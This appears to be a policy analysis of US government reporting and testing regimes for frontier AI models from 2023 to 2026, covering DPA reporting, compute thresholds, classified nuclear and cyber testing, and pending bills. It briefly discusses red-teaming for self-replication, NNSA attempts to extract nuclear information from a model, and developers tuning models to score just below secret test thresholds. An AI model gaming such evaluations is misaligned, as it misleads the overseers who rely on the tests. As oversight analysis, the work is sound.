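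The order, printed in the Federal Register, dealt with NIST's part in section 4.1. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance that would help developers red-team their own models. Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary only 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. The duty fell on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights) that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report on:

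- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

BIS sent a compulsory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. BIS was a natural choice for this work because it already surveyed whole industries for the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies.

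The work of NIST and BIS overlapped only on red-teaming. Once NIST had written its guidance, developers were to report the results of tests based on it. Until then, they had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 required developers to report such tests but not to run them, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report.

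A large developer might therefore deal with two Commerce offices about the same model, reporting to BIS as required and working with NIST voluntarily.

### Which models were large enough

The order set its thresholds in computing power, which a developer can estimate before training starts. It covered a general model if training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much.

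Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

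A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens it would need 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have nothing to report. A biological model with 20 billion parameters would reach the lower threshold with about 850 billion tokens.

Whether a developer must report a model also depends on how the developer counts the operations used in training. Computers often do a multiplication and an addition together as a single step. BIS later specified that such a step counts as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would get half the total and could train a model with twice as much computation without reporting it.

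The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in a single data center, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory do 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. In practice, clusters train at well below their theoretical maximum speed, so the threshold covered those that could realistically train a reportable model in about a month.

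Computing power is a convenient trigger for reporting because companies already budget for it. But it is a poor measure of danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. To account for this, the order told the secretary to update the thresholds regularly.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register to turn its survey into a permanent reporting duty. The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including universities and companies' foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese developer training a model in China would not have had to report to BIS. Another part of section 4.2, which relied on a different law, on economic emergencies, required Commerce to propose rules under which cloud companies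 would report large training runs by foreign customers renting American computers.

Suppose that in March 2025 a developer had planned to start a reportable training run in August. Under the proposed rule, it would have had to email BIS its plans for the following six months by April 15, the next quarterly date. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to respond to requests for clarification. By early summer, the government could have learned how the company meant to protect a model it hadn't started training. Under the voluntary agreements, the center may first see a model shortly before its release.

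The quarterly schedule also left a gap, because a developer that settled its plans on April 16 could have waited until July 15 to report them, and a fast training run might have finished by then. After a reportable activity, a company would have had to write to BIS every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing new to report.

BIS's questions would have covered the subjects in the order, but BIS wrote in the rule that they "may not be limited to" these. It could have asked about anything related to a model's safety and reliability, or to national security risks. BIS kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and planned a separate survey for biological models. For clusters, it proposed raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. The rule would not have let BIS test a model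 or delay its release.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Zero was possible because the threshold for general models was higher than the computing used to train "all or virtually all models in use". BIS estimated that reporting would take these companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work, which is trivial for a company that can afford such a training run.

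The government said it needed to "keep pace with new developments in AI technology", according to a statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the rule's use of computing thresholds. That objection is reasonable if the thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but weaker if they only decide which companies have to answer questions, because a company with a harmless model would spend a few weeks on paperwork and could say in its answers that the model is harmless.

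Storage is a more serious problem. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A file describing how every leading developer guards its weights would be very useful to a thief. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about the 2026 voluntary framework, which also gathers sensitive details about models in federal systems.

### After January 2025

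BIS never finished the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024, and two months later Trump revoked the order that had called for it. In his June 2026 order, Trump asks developers to cooperate and doesn't use the Defense Production Act to make them report. The order invokes no statute for its framework, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*.

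The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI, but not the power to collect them, which comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act. President Obama delegated that power to the Commerce Department in 2012 through Executive Order 13603, which is still in effect, and the department delegated it to BIS. If the administration wanted another compulsory survey of AI developers, BIS could therefore probably send one without a new executive order. BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Defense Department notice of a joint survey with BIS of about 500 manufacturers, on obstacles to 3D printing for defense.

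Section 705 of the Defense Production Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11. Most of the Act ends on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that never expire, and section 705 isn't one of them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, but Congress let the Act lapse in October and November 2025. The extension to December 11, printed in the Congressional Record, was part of a temporary spending law that the President signed on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

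If BIS's reporting rule had been in force in 2025, one of its quarterly deadlines, October 15, would have fallen during the lapse. A developer could have argued that BIS had no power to require a report that day.

The DPA Modernization Act would renew the expiring powers for longer, until September 30, 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

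### Can a 1950 law support AI reporting?

Section 705 gives the President broad power to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. It specifically covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. It also allows inspections of records, premises and property, which goes well beyond the questionnaire that BIS proposed.

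BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missiles, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would need the best models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know who was building such models, how reliable they were, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The government also had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

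The first part of this argument is strong, because asking which companies can build an important product, what they plan and how secure they are is an ordinary industry study. The link to defense production is weaker when BIS asks whether a chatbot could help a terrorist with a biological weapon. BIS said the answers would show whether the government needed to invest in the defense industry to counter the danger. A skeptical judge could reply that this was disguised safety regulation, particularly since the executive order behind the rule was mostly about AI safety.

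Critics of the Act see this as part of a wider pattern. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general economic tool by stretching the meaning of national defense. A paper from the free-market Mercatus Center also pointed to the order's reliance on a "Cold War–era law". Both complaints apply beyond AI, since presidents have also used the Act for medical supplies during the pandemic, clean energy and mining. Some members of Congress objected to the clean energy uses.

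No court ruled on the AI reports before Trump revoked the order. A challenger could have cited two recent Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The government could have answered that section 705 expressly mentions reports and leaves much to the President's discretion. It could also have argued that a few thousand hours of paperwork for at most 15 rich companies is not a major economic question.

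The government's reading seems the better one for reports on training plans, ownership and security, and defensible for test results that a company already has. It would be much harder to defend if BIS had tried to make companies run new tests or had made release depend on its approval. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Section 705 is a power to collect information, so it would be a poor basis for deciding who may release a model.

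The Act's penalties are also a weak deterrent. A person who willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer. Prison would probably worry its executives more, but prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful.

### What the separation protected, and what it cost

The main argument for keeping compulsory reporting apart from voluntary testing is that developers may be more candid with testers who make no legal demands. Under Biden's order, BIS handled the compulsory reporting, so the center could ask developers for voluntary help.

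Events in 2024 are mildly encouraging on this point. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements with NIST seven months after BIS's first compulsory survey and less than two weeks before BIS published its proposed rule. Compulsory reporting to another part of the same department evidently didn't deter them. It may even have helped, since a company that expects to hand over its test results anyway gives up less by agreeing to voluntary testing.

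Separating the two causes problems when the offices know different things about the same model. Suppose a developer tells BIS that its model, with the safeguards removed, found serious flaws in widely used software. The center then tests a version that still refuses dangerous requests, and finds much less. If nobody compares the two results, BIS has evidence that the center's test was too weak, but the staff at the center who could repeat the test don't know. The center may also never ask to test a model that a company uses only internally, even though the company has told BIS about it.

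Officials planned for NIST and BIS to share some information, but only what NIST would give BIS was clear. NIST's guidance would shape BIS's questions, as the order provided and as Buchanan explained in 2024. The order also required companies to inform "the Federal Government", which is broad enough to include NIST, and Kelly had spoken of the two offices learning from each other's work. But the proposed rule didn't name NIST as a recipient of the reports or describe any procedure for passing them on. BIS sometimes adds questions to its surveys for a partner agency, so NIST could perhaps have become one.

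Confidentiality was another obstacle. Section 705 forbids publishing or disclosing the information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. The proposed rule promised companies this protection but didn't explain whether BIS could show a report to the center's testers. A cautious official would probably not have shared it.

The arrangement also required companies to give their most sensitive information to BIS, an agency they had reason to fear. BIS can punish companies for breaking export rules, and the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. The center couldn't punish companies, but it had no clear right to see the information. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the testers compel information but not punish companies, as it did for NIST's investigations of building failures.

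A limited exchange of information between BIS and the center would have solved much of the problem. The center needs to know which large models exist, when their training will end, and what the developers' own tests found. It doesn't need to know how a company guards its weights, so BIS could withhold that information. Companies would also want limits on what BIS or any other regulator could do with results the center sent back. H.R. 9363, a House bill, would ban the regulatory use of shared information.

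The division may have helped the center survive. When Trump revoked the order, the center could continue under NIST's ordinary powers and its agreements with companies. An office known mainly for sending compulsory questionnaires would have been a more obvious target for an administration that opposed Biden's approach, though nobody can say whether a combined office would have closed. The reporting ended because it depended on a president's order and the next president disagreed with it, not because it was compulsory or because BIS ran it. A reporting duty in a statute would have remained law until Congress repealed it, wherever Congress had put the testers.

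Since the revocation, the center has had to learn about unfinished American models from developers or other agencies. BIS no longer asks about models that companies keep for their own use.

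## Testing for classified risks through other agencies

The center could use reports from other agencies to choose which models to test. For some risks, it also needs those agencies' classified information to grade a model's answers. How much this information matters depends on the subject.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about weapon design and the production of nuclear materials, even within the government.

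The center can learn much more about cyberattacks by itself, because testers don't need a clearance to see whether a model can break into a practice network. The NSA can add what an unclassified test leaves out, such as undisclosed software flaws, the actual defenses of military networks, and the methods foreign hackers are using. Chemical and biological weapons fall in between. Textbooks and journals cover much of the science, but intelligence agencies may know the steps at which particular terrorist groups have failed, which is where help from a model would matter most.

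### A nuclear test, step by step

Suppose the government wants to know whether a new model could help somebody past the hard parts of building a nuclear weapon. Under the arrangements the government made in 2024, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The center negotiates access with the developer, for the Energy Department as well as for Commerce.
2. The developer, or a cloud company working for it, loads the model onto computers approved for secret work.
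3. NNSA's specialists write the questions, some of them from classified information. The center's staff can help with whatever needs no secrets, such as how to word the prompts and how often to repeat them.
4. The testers question the model in its ordinary form, and then a version with extra training meant to bring out more of its abilities.
5. Weapons experts grade the answers. They can share the results with staff at the center who have clearances and a need to know.

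The developer is harder to inform. Suppose the model answers six of 40 secret questions correctly. If NNSA sent back the graded test, anyone holding it could pick out the six correct answers, each of them a nuclear secret. A list of the questions the model got right would be almost as bad, because the developer could ask the model those questions again. NNSA therefore has to keep the grades and send something less specific, such as the general level of risk, the broad subjects that need stronger safeguards, or an explanation of how to recognize a worrying request.

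NNSA took the last of these approaches with Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot continued with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings.

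After about a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff read it. The staff used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. Anthropic couldn't show NNSA its users' private conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial ones from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked the labels.

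The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying examples and never flagged a harmless one. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right. These figures also reveal the mix of examples. If *w* is the share that were worrying, and every error was a missed one, then

0.052 × *w* = 0.038, so *w* ≈ 0.73.

Only about a quarter of the examples were harmless. In a test with 300 examples, that would be about 80, and even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level). Real users hardly ever ask about nuclear weapons, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. If ten conversations in a million are worrying, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would flag about 1,000 harmless ones alongside those ten.

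When Anthropic ran the classifier on real conversations, it found false alarms, particularly when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was there. So the arrangement produced a working safeguard without giving the company the secrets behind it. Anthropic said its evaluations with NNSA were continuing, and it planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

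Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, with a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so one that wasn't trained on nuclear secrets can't reveal any. But a model might still save a weapons program time by putting together published facts that are hard to find or easy to misread. NNSA's experts are better placed than anyone to judge who is right, but because their findings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier guards against a real danger.

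### The division of labor in 2024

Anthropic worked directly with NNSA because the pilot began before the government had settled which agency would do what. Commerce and Energy divided the work in the agreement they finished signing that August. President Biden then endorsed a similar division in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated October 24.

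The memorandum made the center the main government contact for developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. The memorandum expressly left nuclear risk to the Energy Department. The department's NNSA was to develop both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear risk and complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

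The NSA was to develop fast classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks. It had a unit for this, the AI Security Center, but had created it for a somewhat different purpose. When the NSA's director announced the unit, Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* described its aim as understanding threats to AI and making the systems used by the military and its suppliers more secure.

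For chemical and biological weapons, the memorandum called only for a pilot project at the Department of Energy and a plan for classified tests. One of its conditions was that nobody could mistake the tests for weapons development. A secret government program that asks a model for better ways to spread a disease could alarm another country's intelligence service.

The memorandum also required any agency that tested a model to share the results with the center within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the center would tell the developer. The center and the Department of Energy would each report to the President at least once a year. The center couldn't run the classified tests itself, but it would know about them and could compare their results with its own.

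It is hard to know how much of this happened. The first deadlines for the classified tests fell on February 21, 2025, a month after Trump took office, and he left the memorandum in force for another 16 months. The required reports were for the President, not the public, so outsiders can't check whether the agencies wrote them.

The center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: parts of the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop test methods together, share experts and equipment, and conduct joint risk assessments.

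TRAINS continued after the change of administration and had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. NIST's announcement and its later update don't name any assessment that the taskforce has finished. The center's May 2026 agreements with developers do mention regular feedback through the taskforce. It may be useful mainly as a way for experts to talk to each other, which would leave little for the public to see.

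The Commerce–Energy agreement also seems to be still formally in effect. The signed copy from the Department of Energy has a five-year term, so the agreement runs until August 2029 unless one side leaves. The two departments planned to announce it within 30 days of signing but took more than two months, judging by the date on the Department of Energy's announcement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

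### From the AI Action Plan to a quarrel over testing

The Trump administration at first kept the center in the middle of this work. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan as a broad strategy on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The May 2026 agreements, which the center had renegotiated to reflect the plan, allow classified testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The center can therefore bring in NNSA or the NSA without each agency having to negotiate its own agreement with the developer.

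By then, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made the question of who tests what more urgent. The company had held the model back because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the NSA and the center had access to it in late April, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not. CISA, part of Homeland Security, defends the government's civilian networks and helps protect infrastructure such as power grids. Without the model, it lacked a tool that could have helped it find weaknesses in those networks.

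In May, the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed that report and concluded from the plans for a new order that the administration preferred that the intelligence agencies lead.

Trump called off a planned signing that month. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that an earlier draft envisioned 90 days of government access before a model's release. Trump said he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

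### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The testing provisions are in section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register. The Treasury, the NSA (on behalf of the defense secretary) and CISA (on behalf of the homeland security secretary) lead the work. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, and had 60 days, until August 1, to do two things.

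One was to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets the threshold and must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. NIST has a right to be heard when the agencies design the process, but it has no such right on the threshold because the order doesn't include it among the officials the director must consult.

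The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models exceed it. Most readers assume the director does both. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

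The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although many summaries say it ends at public release. If a developer planned to give the model to selected banks and utilities on November 1 and to everyone else on December 1, the government could have it from October 2, about two months before the public. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part.

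Finally, section 3 does not authorize any compulsory license or approval for new models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, thinks this protects developers less than it seems to. "You can decline the program," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quotes. "You can't decline the label." He is right about models on the market, which the NSA can test without the developer's permission. Before release, though, the NSA can't test a model unless the developer provides it, so the developer can avoid the label by withholding it.

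Section 3 doesn't deal with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it doesn't cancel the center's agreements or stop its unclassified cyber tests. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order leaves it unclear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks. By then the center had spent more than two years on that kind of work.

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline, but the White House has kept its contents secret. In August, an NSA official didn't say whether any developer had yet given the agency an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

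### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, on June 5, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum. Its 15 addressees don't include the commerce secretary, who was one of the addressees of Biden's memorandum.

Biden's memorandum covered both what the public might do with a model and how the government should use AI, but it gave the center a role only in the first. Trump's is mostly about government use. It calls for the military and intelligence agencies to get the best models without delay and to make sure that no company can switch those models off.

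Testing appears mainly as a way to check that these systems are reliable and secure. By October 3, 2026, the NSA and the intelligence agencies were to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. By the same date, the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and copying. The partnerships could include joint red-teaming, which gives the NSA a second reason to approach developers about testing.

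The memorandum doesn't restate the old division of labor. Its public text assigns nobody to test commercial models for nuclear risks, though a classified annex might. NNSA can continue this testing under its ordinary powers and its agreement with Commerce. The center remains industry's main contact, but only because the commerce secretary has designated it.

| | October 2024 memorandum | June 2026 order and memorandum |
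|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers | The center | None named |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA, in coordination with the center | NSA, Treasury and CISA, after consulting NIST |
| Nuclear tests | NNSA | No assignment in the public text |
| Chemical and biological tests | The center for unclassified ones, a plan for classified ones | No assignment in the public text |
| Sharing of results | With the center within 30 days | With developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
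| Reports to the President on findings | At least once a year | None required |

### Partnership or handover

In 2024 the center was to be one of several partners and to collect the results. In June 2026 the President assigned the classified part of cyber testing to security agencies and no longer required them to report their findings to the center.

The case for the handover is that the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than any civilian agency and already has the staff and secure computers. It also defends military networks, so it can act at once on a flaw that a model uncovers. There is also a decent argument for keeping the threshold secret, since developers who knew exactly where it was could adjust a model to score just below it on the government's tests without making it much less dangerous.

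But a civilian tester needs classified information least when testing for cyberattack risks, as the center's published tests of Chinese models show. The center does need a partner to test for nuclear weapons risks, yet the new documents make no provision for that. If secrecy were the main reason for the change, one would expect the opposite. The administration may instead have been responding to the danger that Mythos had made obvious.

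The handover also makes duplicated requests more likely. A developer with a very capable model might get requests from the center under its voluntary agreement, from the NSA under the framework, from the NSA and Energy under Memorandum 11, and from NNSA about nuclear risks. Each could ask for a version without safeguards and several days of an engineer's time. Memorandum 11 tells agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", but the 2024 memorandum had named an office to do this. Two independent tests can be worthwhile because one may catch the other's mistakes, but only if somebody sees both sets of results.

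The NSA may want to use these models as well as test them. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", which Defense One pointed out could cover both. The same article cites a New York Times report that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos, both to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The doubts that Dual_EC_DRBG raised about the NSA's motives therefore apply to its requests for models too.

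Foreign developers have more reason to hesitate. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that sending a model to an American signals intelligence agency for secret evaluation may cause them trouble with their own governments. Chinese companies have submitted programs to NIST's face recognition tests, but they seem very unlikely to send them to the NSA.

Classified results are also of little use to anyone outside the government. A hospital deciding whether to install an urgent security update would like to know that a new model can exploit the flaw, but it can't read the NSA's assessment. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter noting that reports that the center had halted its own publications came soon after the order. If neither tester publishes its findings, the public has to rely on what developers choose to publish.

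In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. If a faulty test made a model look weaker than it is, the NSA would conclude that the model falls below the threshold, and nobody else would have the scores, the test or the threshold to show otherwise. The director could also raise the threshold to spare a company a delay, and outsiders couldn't tell this from an honest technical revision. The director must consult other officials, but none of them can overrule the decision.

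Combining the two roles has the advantage of speed. Models improve within months, and an agency that sees a test become too easy can change it immediately. Liu accepts that bringing in outside assessors, as she proposes, would take more time and money.

A smaller change would let a few cleared staff from the center rerun some of the NSA's tests and put any disagreement in writing. The Commerce–Energy agreement already allows cleared Commerce staff to learn Energy's classified conclusions, and section 3 lets the lead agencies work with others as appropriate, so the NSA could probably agree to this without a new order. The center would need people good enough to find the NSA's mistakes, and NIST had too few of them when it accepted Dual_EC_DRBG.

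## Operating without an act of Congress

President Trump could give classified cyber testing to the NSA in June 2026 without asking Congress, because Congress had never given that work to anyone else. No statute establishes the center, so it relies on NIST's general powers to develop test methods, make research agreements and set up testbeds. Those powers are enough for voluntary testing, but they belong to NIST, which could use them through a different office or leave most of them unused.

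### What a commerce secretary can change

A commerce secretary does not need a vote in Congress to rename the center, rewrite its mission, replace its director, move its staff to other parts of NIST, end its agreements with developers, or close it. Howard Lutnick changed the name and the mission in June 2025. Around April 2026, he invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center, according to a senior Commerce official cited in a report by The Information that Reuters relayed.

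The secretary can't give the center the power to demand models, because Congress hasn't authorized it. Closing the center would end its tests of unreleased models, but NIST would still have to support AI standards and maintain its risk management framework, because its AI mandate requires both.

Congress has funded the center without passing a law to establish it. It appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. This lets the center pay its staff, and it is good evidence that Congress knows about the center and doesn't object to it. But an appropriation doesn't define the center's duties or protect what developers tell the testers. And because the $10 million is a maximum, the commerce secretary has some room to spend less.

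Congress also has to approve the money each year. The AI mandate authorized spending only through fiscal year 2025, and a House rule lets any member object to funding a program that has no current authorization. The House often waives that rule and funds such programs anyway, so it is a minor obstacle.

### Why the center survived 2025

Many people expected Trump to end the institute when he returned to office. Three days after revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110, he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

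The institute outlasted Biden's order partly because the order hadn't created it. The revocation ended the tasks the order had given to NIST and the Commerce Department, but closing the institute would have taken a separate decision, which nobody made.

It's less clear why the new leadership chose to keep the center. It had support from both parties, and MacKenzie pointed out that NIST's work evaluating advanced AI had begun under the first Trump administration, which would have made it easier for the second to treat the center as its own. MacKenzie's advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted the center to continue, so it had reason to describe the change generously.

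A less flattering explanation, which fits the facts at least as well, is that the office survived because it was useful to Lutnick. He could have it deal with industry, compare Chinese models with American ones, and argue against foreign regulation. No law defined its purpose, so he could give it those jobs with an announcement. If Congress had written "safety" into its purposes, he might have had to choose between running an office he disliked and depriving it of money and staff. The lack of a statute therefore probably helped the office survive, but it also let Lutnick change what the office was for.

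### Earlier attempts to write it into law

Congress could have settled the matter before Trump returned to office. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the first version of the Future of AI Innovation Act. That September the House Science Committee approved a bill for a center to support research on the robustness, resilience and safety of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Neither bill reached a floor vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

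It is not certain why the bills died. The House committee acted less than two months before a presidential election, which left only a few crowded weeks at the end of the year to pass them. After Trump won, Republicans would also have been voting to make permanent an office linked to an order he had promised to repeal. Both explanations are inferred from the timing, and either might have been enough to stop the bills.

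The four senators who introduced the 2024 Senate bill (Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper) tried again on February 26, 2026, with the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952. The bill would add the center to NIST's basic act and give it the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. Its 17 listed functions range from work close to what the center does now, such as supporting red-teaming and examining safeguards against weapons development, to work far from it, such as drawing up a list of high-priority occupations for AI training.

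S. 3952 would make the center more of a standards office than a tester of unreleased models. The center could assess systems using public or volunteered information, but the bill's section on it doesn't mention classified tests, and the confidentiality clause could hinder them. A company would decide which of its information was confidential, and only the company and the center could then see it. Other agencies could receive aggregated information with identifying details removed. If a developer marked its whole submission confidential, the center apparently couldn't show it to the weapons experts at NNSA, even if both the developer and the center wanted their help.

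Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) covers much more than testing, including deepfakes, education and protection for whistleblowers. It would require NIST to establish the center only if Congress provided money, and it lists evaluating models among the activities that the center "may" carry out. So a director who thought the center should only write guidelines could legally stop testing.

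Lieu's bill deals more directly than the others with pressure on the center's scientists. It would require the center to follow federal scientific integrity policies and to let employees, outside researchers and members of the public report violations anonymously. If a secretary told the center to soften a finding about an American model, an employee could complain anonymously. The secretary could still shelve the report, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

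| | S. 3952 | Lieu's bill | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Required, using public or volunteered information | Allowed | Required, with a process for voluntary agreements |
| Classified tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Expressly allowed |
| Company information | Only the company and the center may see what the company marks confidential | Regulators may not use it | Regulators may not use it, and publication needs consent |
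| New regulatory or enforcement powers | None | None | None |
| End date for the center's section | None | Six years | Five years |

### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

H.R. 9363 has come furthest. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on June 18, 2026, with one Democrat and three other Republicans. A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0, after replacing the text with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). According to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members then added standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and assessments of AI that does AI research by itself.

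The bill would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST. This would be the office's fourth name. The secretary could study moving the center, but could no longer close it or take it out of NIST without Congress. The secretary would also have three months to appoint a qualified director. Since the director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, the bill wouldn't have prevented the leadership changes in 2026.

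*Voluntary agreements.* The center would have to set up a process through which developers outside China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could accept or refuse classified or unclassified tests, which could cover cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Commerce Department now has the center lead only unclassified evaluations, so the bill would give it a firmer basis for taking part in classified ones. But the bill provides no secure computers and no right to other agencies' secrets. It would only require the director to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

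H.R. 9363 applies mainly to "covered" systems, which the center would have 180 days to define publicly, in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and CISA. The bill wouldn't change the NSA's secret threshold for covered frontier models. A model could therefore meet one definition but not the other, and its developer would need to ask both agencies what they expected.

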